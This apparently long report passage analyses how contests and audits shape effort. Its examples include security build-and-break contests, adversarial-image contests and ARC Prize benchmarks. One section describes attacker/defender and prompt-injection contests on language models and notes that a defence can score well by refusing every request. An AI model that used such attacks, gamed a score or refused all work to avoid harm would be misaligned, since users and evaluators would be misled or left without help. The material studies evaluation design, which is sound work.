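An audit can also discourage the conduct it is meant to protect. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied purchasing by public bodies in Chile, where the government wanted officials to buy through open auctions where possible rather than directly from a supplier they chose. The national comptroller decided whom to audit partly by a secret score with cutoffs, so the researchers could compare similar bodies just above and just below a cutoff. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their purchases made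 by auction, measured by value, was 7 to 9 points lower, and the share made by direct contract was 6 to 8 points higher. Officials justified over half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies, an excuse that is hard to disprove.

To find out why, Gerardino and colleagues arranged for the comptroller to record its checks on another 105 contracts. Auditors made about 51 checks on an auction and found 4.5 faults on average, compared with 19 checks and 1.8 faults on a direct contract. Adjusting for the type and size of purchase hardly changed the gap in checks. Officials who followed the government's advice thus gave auditors more opportunities to find mistakes. In a survey, 73 per cent of the officials surveyed said the consequences of such findings were at least as bad as a 5 per cent pay cut.

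The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Because crossing the cutoff changed the audit status of fewer than one body in five, the figures imply that an audit moved 38 to 49 per cent of spending away from auctions. Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable. The effect roughly halved the following year. The comptroller was not selecting high performers, so the study is better evidence on what auditors should check than on whom they should audit.

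A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted faults in everything a team handed over, because a team that supplied detailed documentation and its own tests would give the inspectors more to criticize than one that supplied only a program. Gerardino and colleagues suggest equalizing the number of checks, or looking more closely at why someone took the simpler route. The hospital could put every winner through the same trials and count missing documentation as a fault.

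Finally, the sponsor has to be willing to fail a winner. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) describes the online anger that followed one such decision, in a contest with more than 2,000 entries. A team can dispute a judgement that its code is too complicated more easily than it can defend using stolen test answers. A sponsor that has already announced the winner has even more reason to be lenient.

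Sinclair-Desgagné notes that the scheme requires a strong commitment from the auditor. By the time the hospital inspects the winner, the teams have finished their work, so a strict audit can no longer improve it. But if teams expect the hospital to overlook half of all failures, they will raise scored work from 1 unit to 1.29 and cut unscored work from 1.5 units to 0.86.

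## Contests in which some teams build and others break

In a build-and-break contest, some teams submit systems and others, the breakers, look for flaws in them. Breakers earn points for each flaw they prove, and the team that built the system loses points. An audit depends on inspectors who know where to look and on a sponsor willing to fail a winner. Here, the sponsor doesn't have to think of the flaws in advance, and the breakers have no reason to be lenient. If breakers in the hospital's contest showed that a program fails on scans from the second machine, its builders would lose points for a weakness that the original score didn't measure.

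### The price of a flaw

Suppose each unit of unscored work removes one flaw that would cost the hospital 1. Breakers find each remaining flaw with probability q, and the builders then lose P points. With a prize spread of 4 and noise of 1.13, a point is worth 1 to a team, so the reward for a unit of unscored work is qP. In the two-effort illustration, builders then choose

e₁ = 2 − ⅔qP

e₂ = (4/3)qP

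| Chance of discovery, q | Points lost per flaw, P | Scored effort | Unscored effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A hospital that expects breakers to find half of the flaws should therefore set the penalty for each flaw found at twice the harm it does. (This ignores luck in what breakers find, which would add noise to the score and weaken both incentives.) But q, the chance that breakers find a flaw, varies between kinds of flaw. If breakers find one kind nine times out of ten and another one time in ten, and both carry the same penalty, builders gain nine times as much from preventing the first. Raising the penalty doesn't help with a flaw that nobody can find, because the penalty is never applied.

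Breakers also choose what to look for based on how many points it earns. If a security flaw is worth 100 points and takes ten hours to find, while a minor bug is worth 25 and takes one hour, they will look for minor bugs. Splitting the points among everyone who reports the same flaw counteracts this. If three teams report the same minor bug, each earns about 8 points an hour, so the security flaw, at 10 points an hour, becomes the better choice.

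Even in theory, such a contest won't produce flawless systems. If builders left no flaws, breakers would stop looking, and builders could then be careless without being caught.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

The best-documented contest of this kind comes from the University of Maryland. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes its 2015 contests, which attracted 116 teams. A longer paper with the same title (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) adds a 2016 contest, for a total of 156 teams. Most entrants were finishing a series of online security courses, and they had programmed for nearly ten years on average. The 2015 tasks were a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system and a pair of programs representing a cash machine and its bank. The 2016 task was a database that controls what each user can read or change.

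Each contest had three rounds of about two weeks. In the first, teams wrote the program. A mandatory correctness test was worth 50 points, and a performance test was worth up to 50, depending on where the program fell between the worst and best entries.

In the second round, breakers received the source code of every qualifying program and submitted tests to prove flaws in them. To confirm an ordinary bug, the contest software ran the test on the target and on the organizers' reference program, and accepted the test only if the reference passed and the target failed. Builders lost 25 points for an ordinary bug, 50 for a crash that violated memory safety, and 100 for a breach of security. Breakers earned the same amounts, and the best builders and best breakers won separate prizes.

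Breakers submitted 24,796 tests in the log contest, and the software accepted 9,482. Many of these exposed the same flaws, but the software could not identify the duplicates. Builders had a reason to do so in the third round, because if a single repair made several failing tests pass, the organizers treated those tests as one flaw and deducted points only once. Breakers who had found the same flaw then split its points. The organizers only had to check that each repair dealt with a single flaw, which usually took a minute or two. In the log contest, 375 repairs accounted for 2,252 reports. One full-time organizer and two part-time judges could run the event.

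The scheme relied on builders to make repairs, and many did not. Repairs covered only 24, 39 and 45 per cent of the accepted reports in the log, bank and database contests. Parker and colleagues suspect that teams far from a prize saw no reason to recover points, and that online students needed only a pass. In 2016 the organizers offered some entrants prizes further down the ranking, but participation in the repair round did not rise. The points builders lost to breakers therefore depended partly on who had submitted repairs, and Parker and colleagues conclude that these points were not a good measure of code quality.

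The same indifference weakens the contest's protection against collusion. Parker and colleagues argue that builders and breakers have no reason to help each other, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But builders who have given up on a prize lose nothing by telling a friend about the flaws in their code.

Fulton, Votipka and colleagues changed the rules for a course with 14 student teams (*Understanding the How and the Why*, 2022). Breaking and fixing happened at the same time, and builders lost points for every 24 hours a known flaw remained. The builders repaired 40 of the 59 flaws that breakers had exploited. That looks better, but this figure counts flaws instead of reports, and the students were working for a grade.

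### Speed against security

In the main contests, programs written in C or C++ scored about 113 points more in the first round than programs in other statically typed languages, such as Java and Go. Most of the advantage came from performance. C and C++ also leave programmers to manage memory themselves, which can lead to memory errors that the other languages largely prevent. Since a team lost 100 points for a security breach, it could gain from choosing C even if it expected the choice to cause one extra breach.

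Breakers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs. Parker and colleagues report that, after adjusting for the task and other factors, the odds of having such a flaw were 11 times as high for these programs as for programs in the other statically typed languages. That would be the ratio if, for example, 80 per cent of C and C++ programs had flaws and 26 per cent of the others did. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 50. Because teams chose their own languages, the comparison does not show what would happen if a C programmer switched to Java.

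In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) examined 94 entries over six months. One team had switched off its database's protection against tampering and left a note that this would improve performance. The team may have misread the documentation and thought that another safeguard remained. But the rules encouraged such a choice, because performance earned points at once, while a team lost points for a security flaw only later, and only if someone found it.

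Most of the flaws seem to have come from ignorance rather than haste. Votipka and colleagues found that 78 per cent of entries had at least one flaw caused by misunderstanding a security concept or overlooking the need for it, while only 21 per cent had one caused by a simple programming mistake. A penalty gives builders a reason to learn about security, but in a two-week contest they cannot guard against a danger they have never heard of.

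Nobody has run the contest without its breaking round, so these records don't show how much the penalties improved security. The nearest comparison is with a pilot in which security flaws were worth twice as much as ordinary bugs instead of four times. Parker and colleagues say outcomes were better at the higher ratio, but the pilot also had less interesting performance tests.

### What breakers find and what they miss

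Teams that had built a qualifying program found about four more security flaws than other breakers, and each additional team member was associated with about one more. Specialized software for finding bugs gave no clear advantage. The first result may reflect what people learn by building, which would give entrants an advantage over an outside auditor who has never tried the task. It could also mean that better programmers are better at both building and breaking.

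Votipka and colleagues identified 182 distinct security flaws in the entries they examined. Breakers had exploited 140 of them, and the researchers found the other 42. Breakers caught 38 of the 39 simple mistakes but only 71 per cent of the flaws that came from missing or misunderstood security concepts. They exploited just 12 of the 26 flaws in which a program used a fixed value where it needed an unpredictable one. Such a flaw can be easy to spot in the code but slow to exploit. The organizers would have had to penalize fixed values about twice as heavily as simple mistakes to give builders equal reason to avoid both, but every exploited breach carried the same penalty.

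Fulton and colleagues let breakers submit a written description of a flaw if proving it would take too long, but nobody did. The student breakers preferred obvious targets, exploiting 22 of 25 programming mistakes but 37 of the 54 other flaws. Some subtle flaws went unexploited in programs that had more obvious ones, so an obvious flaw may draw attention away from a subtle one.

The rules for counting flaws also affected which flaws breakers looked for. In the log contest, breakers earned most of their points from ordinary bugs, even though a breach was worth four times as many points. They could report up to ten ordinary bugs in each program but only two breaches, one of privacy and one of integrity, because the tests did not reveal which underlying weakness a breach had exploited. Once a program had one proven integrity breach, its builders lost no more points for a second weakness of that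 kind.

In the database contest, the organizers did not cap security reports in this way and set only an overall limit of five reports per program. Breakers could turn ordinary bugs into apparent breaches by making a program diverge from the reference, so that it seemed to deny service to legitimate users. The organizers noticed this only after the contest. Their definition of a breach had become another proxy score, which breakers had found an easy way to satisfy.

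### Attacks and defences on images

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a competition on adversarial examples at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a program misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, of which 91 aimed for any wrong label and 65 for a particular one.

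The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, limited how far each pixel could change, and gave the altered images to the defences. A defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly, and an attack earned a point each time it caused the kind of error it aimed for. Each entry's final score was in effect an average over all its opponents. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues calculated how each defence had performed against the attack that hurt it most.

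| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A real attacker would choose the attack that works, and by that standard the defence in 24th place was the best. Averaging hid the difference because every attack had the same small weight. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted, so the winner's collapse against one of them lowered its score by only about 0.6 percentage points, and it could have had five more such collapses and still come first.

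Because scores were averaged, fooling the best defence on an image earned an attacker no more than fooling the worst, so attackers had no special reason to study the defences a sponsor would most want to test. They could not have studied their final opponents closely anyway, because the rules did not let attacks probe the defences.

The winning defence cleaned images before classifying them. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team had trained it on 14 kinds of attack, most of them variations on one general method. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences based on cleaning had failed elsewhere when attackers knew about them. The baseline in the table did face attackers who could study it, because its developers released the model after the first round, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

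Attacks also continued to improve. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new method on the three leading defences and three baseline models. The method succeeded 73.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.4 per cent for the attack that won the competition. That average includes the weaker baselines, so it is a poor measure of the leading defences' accuracy, but it shows that the contest had not tested them against the strongest attack available a few months later.

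### Attackers and defenders of language models

Amazon brought the format to AI coding assistants in 2025. Its *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* reports that ten university teams took part in the first Nova AI Challenge. Under the rules, each team specialized in either attack or defence. According to the ACTION Institute, a research centre with members on one of the teams, defenders began with a model built by Amazon, and attackers wrote programs that tried to get it to produce unsafe code during a conversation. Purdue University's PurCL won among the attackers, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's PurpCorn-PLAN won among the defenders.

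Teams met in a series of tournaments and, according to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), received annotated data to help them improve. Repeated rounds make it harder to win with a defence that stops only the first round's attacks, but they also let defenders tune their models to the same few opponents. The ranking does not show how the winner would do against new opponents. For the 2026 challenge, with finals scheduled for September, Amazon again planned a build period followed by tournaments. The new contest covers AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step software projects, which gives attackers more places to look for weaknesses.

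Another contest, Security Arena, ran in March and April 2026 with 21 attacking entries and 20 defending ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that all the entries used the same language model, so teams competed on the software they put around it. The final rounds had 18,422 battles in 21 scenarios that were not in the development set. In a separate test with the organizers' own attacker and defender, the attacker failed in all 50 battles in each of three scenarios. Fifty failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, so a defender facing thousands of attempts could not treat such a scenario as safe.

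Other recent contests invite the public to attack systems that the entrants did not build, and they reward success in different ways. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest that rewarded later solvers less and harder tasks more, which should discourage people from going after easy points. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) included a bonus for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, although a short attack is not necessarily more harmful than a long one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a third contest, whose results exclude exact duplicates. This rule is easy to apply and objective, but two attacks that exploit the same weakness and differ by one character would count twice. Repairs like those in the Maryland contest could have merged the two, because a repair shows which failures have the same cause. Language models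 can rarely be repaired so cleanly, since further training may change many behaviours at once.

If a contest counts only successful attacks, a defence can also score well by making the system useless. For example, a coding assistant that refused every request would never write unsafe code. The Maryland contest avoided this by admitting only programs that passed its correctness tests. *LLMail-Inject* measured how often its defences wrongly flagged harmless messages, using 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive.

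### Hard to find, easy to confirm

Paying breakers makes sense when a flaw takes skill to find but almost none to confirm, as is often the case in software security. A breaker may need days to discover how to read a bank customer's balance, but the organizers can confirm the breach in seconds by checking the balance the breaker reports. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge relied on this asymmetry when it accepted an input that crashed a program as proof of a flaw.

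Making attacks easy to confirm can narrow which ones count, however. *ACEA* (2026), a system for testing language models against attacks, lets organizers specify in advance what evidence will prove that an attack succeeded, so no one has to judge the result. But if the model leaks something else, the system records the leak separately and does not count it as a success. In the Maryland bank contest, the organizers rejected any test that made the target hang, because the breaker's own program could have caused the delay. Builders were therefore not penalized for real weaknesses that made their programs hang.

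Maintainability has the opposite problem, because anyone can claim that code is confusing, but reviewers disagree about whether it is. METR found this when maintainers rejected repairs that their own projects had accepted. If breakers earned points for such complaints, they would submit many, and the judges' taste would decide the contest. A suspected hidden tendency in an AI model is even harder to confirm. Organizers can plant such flaws so that they know the right answer, but entrants then show only that they can find the kinds of flaws the organizers thought of.

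The hospital could use breakers if it defined a flaw as a kind of scan on which the program does badly, such as scans from a particular manufacturer's machine. A single wrong diagnosis should not count, because a program that is 93 per cent accurate gets 7 scans in every 100 wrong, and anyone with enough scans could collect errors without learning anything new. The hospital should test each claim on new scans with known diagnoses. If accuracy on that kind of scan is really 80 per cent, 100 scans would measure it with a standard error of 4 points, enough to distinguish it from 93 per cent. The hospital would also have to limit the number of claims per breaker, or some would submit dozens in the hope that one would be confirmed by chance.

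## Unseen tasks and resource limits as contest rules

Breakers can penalize builders only for the flaws they find. The hospital could instead collect scans from several other manufacturers' machines, keep the choice of machines secret and rank the finished programs on those scans. Teams could not prepare for a particular scanner, so they would have a reason to make their programs work on scanners in general. Sponsors of AI contests often combine held-out tasks of this sort, which entrants cannot see before they submit, with limits on computing power.

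### New examples and new kinds of task

The 2,000 scans in the hospital's original contest were also held out, but they came from the same scanner as the training scans. New examples of a known task, like these scans, guard against overfitting, which seems to be uncommon on Kaggle anyway. They don't prevent teams from neglecting unmeasured quality.

Suppose instead that the hospital waits until the teams have submitted and then draws one make of scanner by lot from N makes. A unit of work on a single make raises accuracy on that make by 1 point. A unit of general work, such as training the program to ignore differences in contrast, raises accuracy on every make by k points, where k is less than 1. The expected gains are

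work on one make: 1/N

general work: k

General work has the higher expected gain once N, the number of possible makes, exceeds 1/k. If k is 0.25, teams should prepare for a particular make when there are three possible makes and work on general methods when there are five. With ten makes, the expected gain from general work is two and a half times that from preparing for one make. The draw adds luck, because a team may happen to have prepared for the make that is drawn. The hospital can reduce that luck by testing on several makes, without changing the expected gains.

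Keeping the draw secret doesn't help the hospital if teams can prepare for many makes of scanner at once. If software that imitates scanners lets one unit of work cover c makes, that work earns c/N, and it beats general work again when c is greater than kN. With ten makes, covering three is enough.

The unfamiliar part of a task can also be the other players. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, entrants trained agents for games that mix cooperation and conflict, and the organizers tested the agents with partners they had never met (Trivedi and colleagues, *Melting Pot Contest*, 2024). An agent that has trained only with copies of itself may rely on habits that new partners don't share. More than 100 teams took part, and several beat the organizers' baselines. The 2024 Concordia contest did something similar with agents built on language models, which had to negotiate and act collectively in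 conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. A poor result in a new scenario is only weak evidence that entrants had tuned their agents to the old ones, since the new scenario may be harder.

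### What limits on computing add

An entrant who cannot foresee the tasks may still get a high score by trying huge numbers of possible answers. In Qiu and colleagues' simplest example, powerful AI tools led both a weak and a strong entrant to do 4.5 units of mechanistic work and no creative work, and both scored 13.5. If the sponsor limits computing so that nobody can do more than 1 unit of mechanistic work, the strong entrant does that 1 unit, adds 2 units of creative work and scores 7. The weak entrant does only the 1 unit of mechanistic work and scores 3. Both scores fall, but the sponsor gets some creative work and can again tell the two entrants apart.

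A time limit also restricts how many answers a program can try. A ban on internet access stops entrants from sending the tasks to a large commercial model. It also keeps the tasks secret, since a program that can send a question to someone else's computer can leak it.

These limits usually apply only to the final run, so a team can still spend as much as it likes on training its program beforehand.

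### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is the best-known contest to combine unseen tasks with resource limits. It uses puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help. But all the puzzles share a format and draw on the same basic ideas, such as symmetry and the behaviour of solid objects, so they fall between new examples of a known task and wholly new tasks.

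The guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists four sets of puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. Teams can train on about 1,000 public puzzles and use another 120 public ones for their own final check. A semi-private set of 120 is for tests that include commercial models, whose developers could in principle record the puzzles sent to them. Scores on a private set of 120 decide the contest. Under the 2025 rules, ARC Prize showed entrants their semi-private scores during the contest and reported private scores once, after it closed.

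The 1,455 teams in 2025 made 15,154 entries, or about ten each. If a team's ten versions were all truly 24 per cent accurate, the best would score about 30 per cent on 120 puzzles by luck. As with the hospital's classifiers, versions that make the same mistakes would gain less. A fresh set of puzzles removes this advantage. Entrants also can't easily work out the answers from their scores, because each answer is a whole grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours.

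Entrants run their programs on Kaggle without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. ARC Prize also requires them to publish their code under a permissive licence before they learn their official private scores, so a team must decide whether to share its method before it knows whether it has won. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but did not publish its solution. The prize therefore went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 per cent, according to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2*.

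The winning methods have changed a good deal since the first contest in 2020. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that year's winner solved about 20 per cent of the original puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of operations from a hand-written library. A library of 100 operations would give 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million sequences of four, so a thousand times more computing would lengthen the sequences searched by only one and a half operations.

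The leading programs of 2024 used test-time training, in which a program trains further on the few examples in each test puzzle before it answers. This method is general in that the program adapts to whatever rule comes up. In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. A team from the chip company NVIDIA combined test-time training with large numbers of synthetic puzzles and won with 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, puts the team's computing cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

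Scores rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent. Four teams passed the 85 per cent target and shared a $150,000 bonus.

The organizers had also changed what the prizes rewarded. An early version of the 2026 rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, based the whole $700,000 on scores, with $425,000 for first place, though the winner also had to publish the code and give an interview. Under the later rules, first place was worth $75,000, and a $275,000 Grand Prize went to the best written account of a solution, which judges marked on six equally weighted criteria. This moved 39 per cent of the money from scores to qualities that judges assessed. The change made little difference to who won, since Chen also took the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle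 Test* (2026).

### Games without instructions

The 2026 contest also introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, so most of it is hidden.

The designers made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Preparing for one game should therefore help little with another, so in terms of the hospital example, c is small.

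The games also had to resist blind search. After the introductory level, a player choosing moves at random must win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The scoring discourages search as well. If a typical good human player needs h actions to finish a level on a first attempt and the program needs a, the program's score for the level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A program that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

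A trial contest in 2025 showed why such a rule was useful. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the picture and tried as many of them as it could to find a solution. It scored 12.58 per cent, nearly twice the score of the runner-up, which also relied on search. The method performed far worse when the organizers began to penalize wasted actions.

In the main contest, a program has one graphics processor and nine hours to play the hidden games, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). With 55 games, that allows under ten minutes per game, close to the 7.4 minutes a typical human attempt takes.

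Halfway through the contest, ARC Prize paid $37,500 to the three leading teams that had published their code. These milestone prizes give teams a reason to share early what they would otherwise keep from rivals. The organizers also advised newcomers to start by copying an existing entry.

The accounts of the first- and third-placed teams fit the theory fairly well. The winner, Tufa Labs, used an open model small enough to run locally and let it write and run its own code. The team found that tools it had hand-made for the games hurt performance, and it credited its gains to better underlying models and the use of images. The third-placed team had built a system for generating and comparing possible moves, but scored highest with all of it switched off. It also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. These are two teams' impressions, not a controlled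 comparison, but both suggest that work aimed at the known games did little to improve scores. However, the second-placed entry included hand-written rules about where to click.

Tufa Labs went on to win the contest with 72.56 per cent. Nobody reached the 100 per cent needed for the $700,000 Grand Prize.

### Inside and outside the limits

ARC Prize also tests commercial models on the semi-private games, without the contest's limits. In March 2026 the best scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. The table gives the results Faisal reports for December.

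| System | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs | Contest limits | 72.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Standard harness | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Provider adapter | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all models under the same conditions. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

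The second harness provides two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses it. OpenAI had objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official test left them out. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on children's-style puzzles was surprising because the model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. With both settings on, its score tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. The rule excluding these settings was meant to keep the comparison fair, but it hid much of what the model could do in normal use.

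The capped winner scored 72.56 per cent, close to the best standard scores, although on a different set of games. The runs differed greatly in cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game.

The gap between capped and uncapped entries was also small in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) noted with surprise that progress on its public leaderboard closely tracked progress in the contest, although leaderboard entrants could use the largest language models and 1,000 times as much computing. The gap widened soon afterwards, when OpenAI's o3, a large model that reasons at length before answering, made a breakthrough on the same puzzles outside the contest. A sponsor who looked only at capped entries would have missed the most important advance of the period.

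The nine-hour limit also doesn't keep expensive computing out of the contest, because most of that computing takes place before the contest run begins. Tufa Labs used a 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained at its own expense. When such models improve, contest scores rise even if the entrants' own methods stay the same.

ARC Prize defends its limits mainly on other grounds. Its stated goal is to make progress available to everyone, and others cannot inspect or rebuild a commercial model behind an online service. It publishes results for commercial models separately, so the contest does not also have to evaluate them.

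### When the resource is the score

Counting actions makes one scarce resource part of the score but leaves computation unmeasured, so a program can run for any length of time between moves without penalty. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, but a person does not need hundreds of dollars' worth of electricity and hardware to play a game. Making fewer moves can also reduce the cost. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent, while at a medium setting it cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent, because it made many more moves.

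AlgoPerf, a contest run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, ranks methods of training neural networks by how quickly the networks reach a set level of performance. All methods run on the same hardware, so nobody can win by buying faster machines. A method has to do well on several kinds of task, including image recognition, speech and translation. In one division entrants may try only a few settings for each task, and in the other the method must choose its own settings. Without these rules, an entrant could spend weeks searching for the best settings and report only the final, fast run.

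After entries closed, the organizers also chose altered versions of the tasks and ran the methods on them. A method that fails on the altered version of a task loses credit for the original. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the first contest drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and that the best methods performed surprisingly well on the altered tasks. The winner in the first division was about 28 per cent faster than the baseline.

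AlgoPerf has an advantage over puzzles because it scores what its sponsor actually wants, which is faster training that saves money. But the altered tasks closely resemble the originals, so success on them is weaker evidence of success on a network of a completely different design.

### Entrants who make their own practice tasks

ARC Prize's own technical report describes how developers can defeat a hidden test. They have a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, then check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what a hidden set might contain. AI has made it easy to reach this case, in which c becomes large.

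The Foundation believes that this has happened to both earlier versions of the benchmark, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but that material could have been the public puzzles or the many online discussions of them, rather than synthetic puzzles. The contest provides clearer evidence, because its 2025 winner openly used synthetic puzzles.

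Scores on public puzzles are especially doubtful. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites the company Poetiq, which found that many language models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. To show this for ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation released a program that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on all the public games. The Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 99 per cent on those games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. They also used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so the total partly reflects luck.

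A lower score on hidden games does not necessarily show that a model was tuned to the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games and 7.78 per cent on the semi-private ones, but the designers made the public games easier.

The Foundation's best evidence on tuning comes from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of TR87 but stayed at 0 on BP35. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the result looks more like uneven transfer than no transfer, although the Foundation concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A team that improved its harness on more games might well extend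 that transfer.

The Foundation distinguishes two kinds of tuning. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular public games, which does not help on private games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training on thousands of invented ones. The official leaderboard tries to exclude domain-specific overfitting by testing models that nobody has specially prepared, though ARC Prize cannot see what a company has trained on. The contest does not try to exclude it, since every entrant is building a program to play ARC-AGI-3. A contest with hidden tasks thus rewards generality only within the sponsor's chosen range of tasks.

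The same doubt applies to the rise of commercial models from 0.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six months. Better general ability, training on similar games and a more suitable harness could all have helped, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Whether skill at puzzles carries over

Some successful puzzle solvers can't do anything else, such as hold a conversation or repair software. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, beating the previous year's winner. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the published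 2025 winner, it reached 31.53 per cent on Kaggle.

The ideas behind a program may be useful on other problems even if the program itself isn't. Case and Danger adapted their method to recover known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements. The Foundation similarly expects the best harnesses to become part of commercial models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. That technique for getting models to reason step by step began outside the models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The organizers also argue that the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as setting goals, planning and remembering, are the ones behind AI's recent proofs in mathematics. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved its open problem while scoring under 8 per cent on the games, so a model evidently doesn't need a high score under the official conditions to do such work.

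ARC Prize has responded to each success by making a new benchmark. It plans to launch the next, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent ideas as well as apply them. Replacing the tasks restores their novelty for a while, but it is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. A hospital could get new kinds of scan more cheaply by borrowing them from other hospitals, and success on those scans would be direct evidence that a system can do the work the hospital needs.

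## Competitions on the alignment of AI systems

An AI system is *aligned*, in the sense used here, if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A hospital can check how a program copes with a new scanner by testing it on some borrowed scans. Alignment is harder to check because a contest can only score what a system does under observation. Organizers have nevertheless run contests on alignment since 2022, and the results are easiest to interpret when the organizers already knew the answer to the problem they set.

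### Why alignment is hard to score

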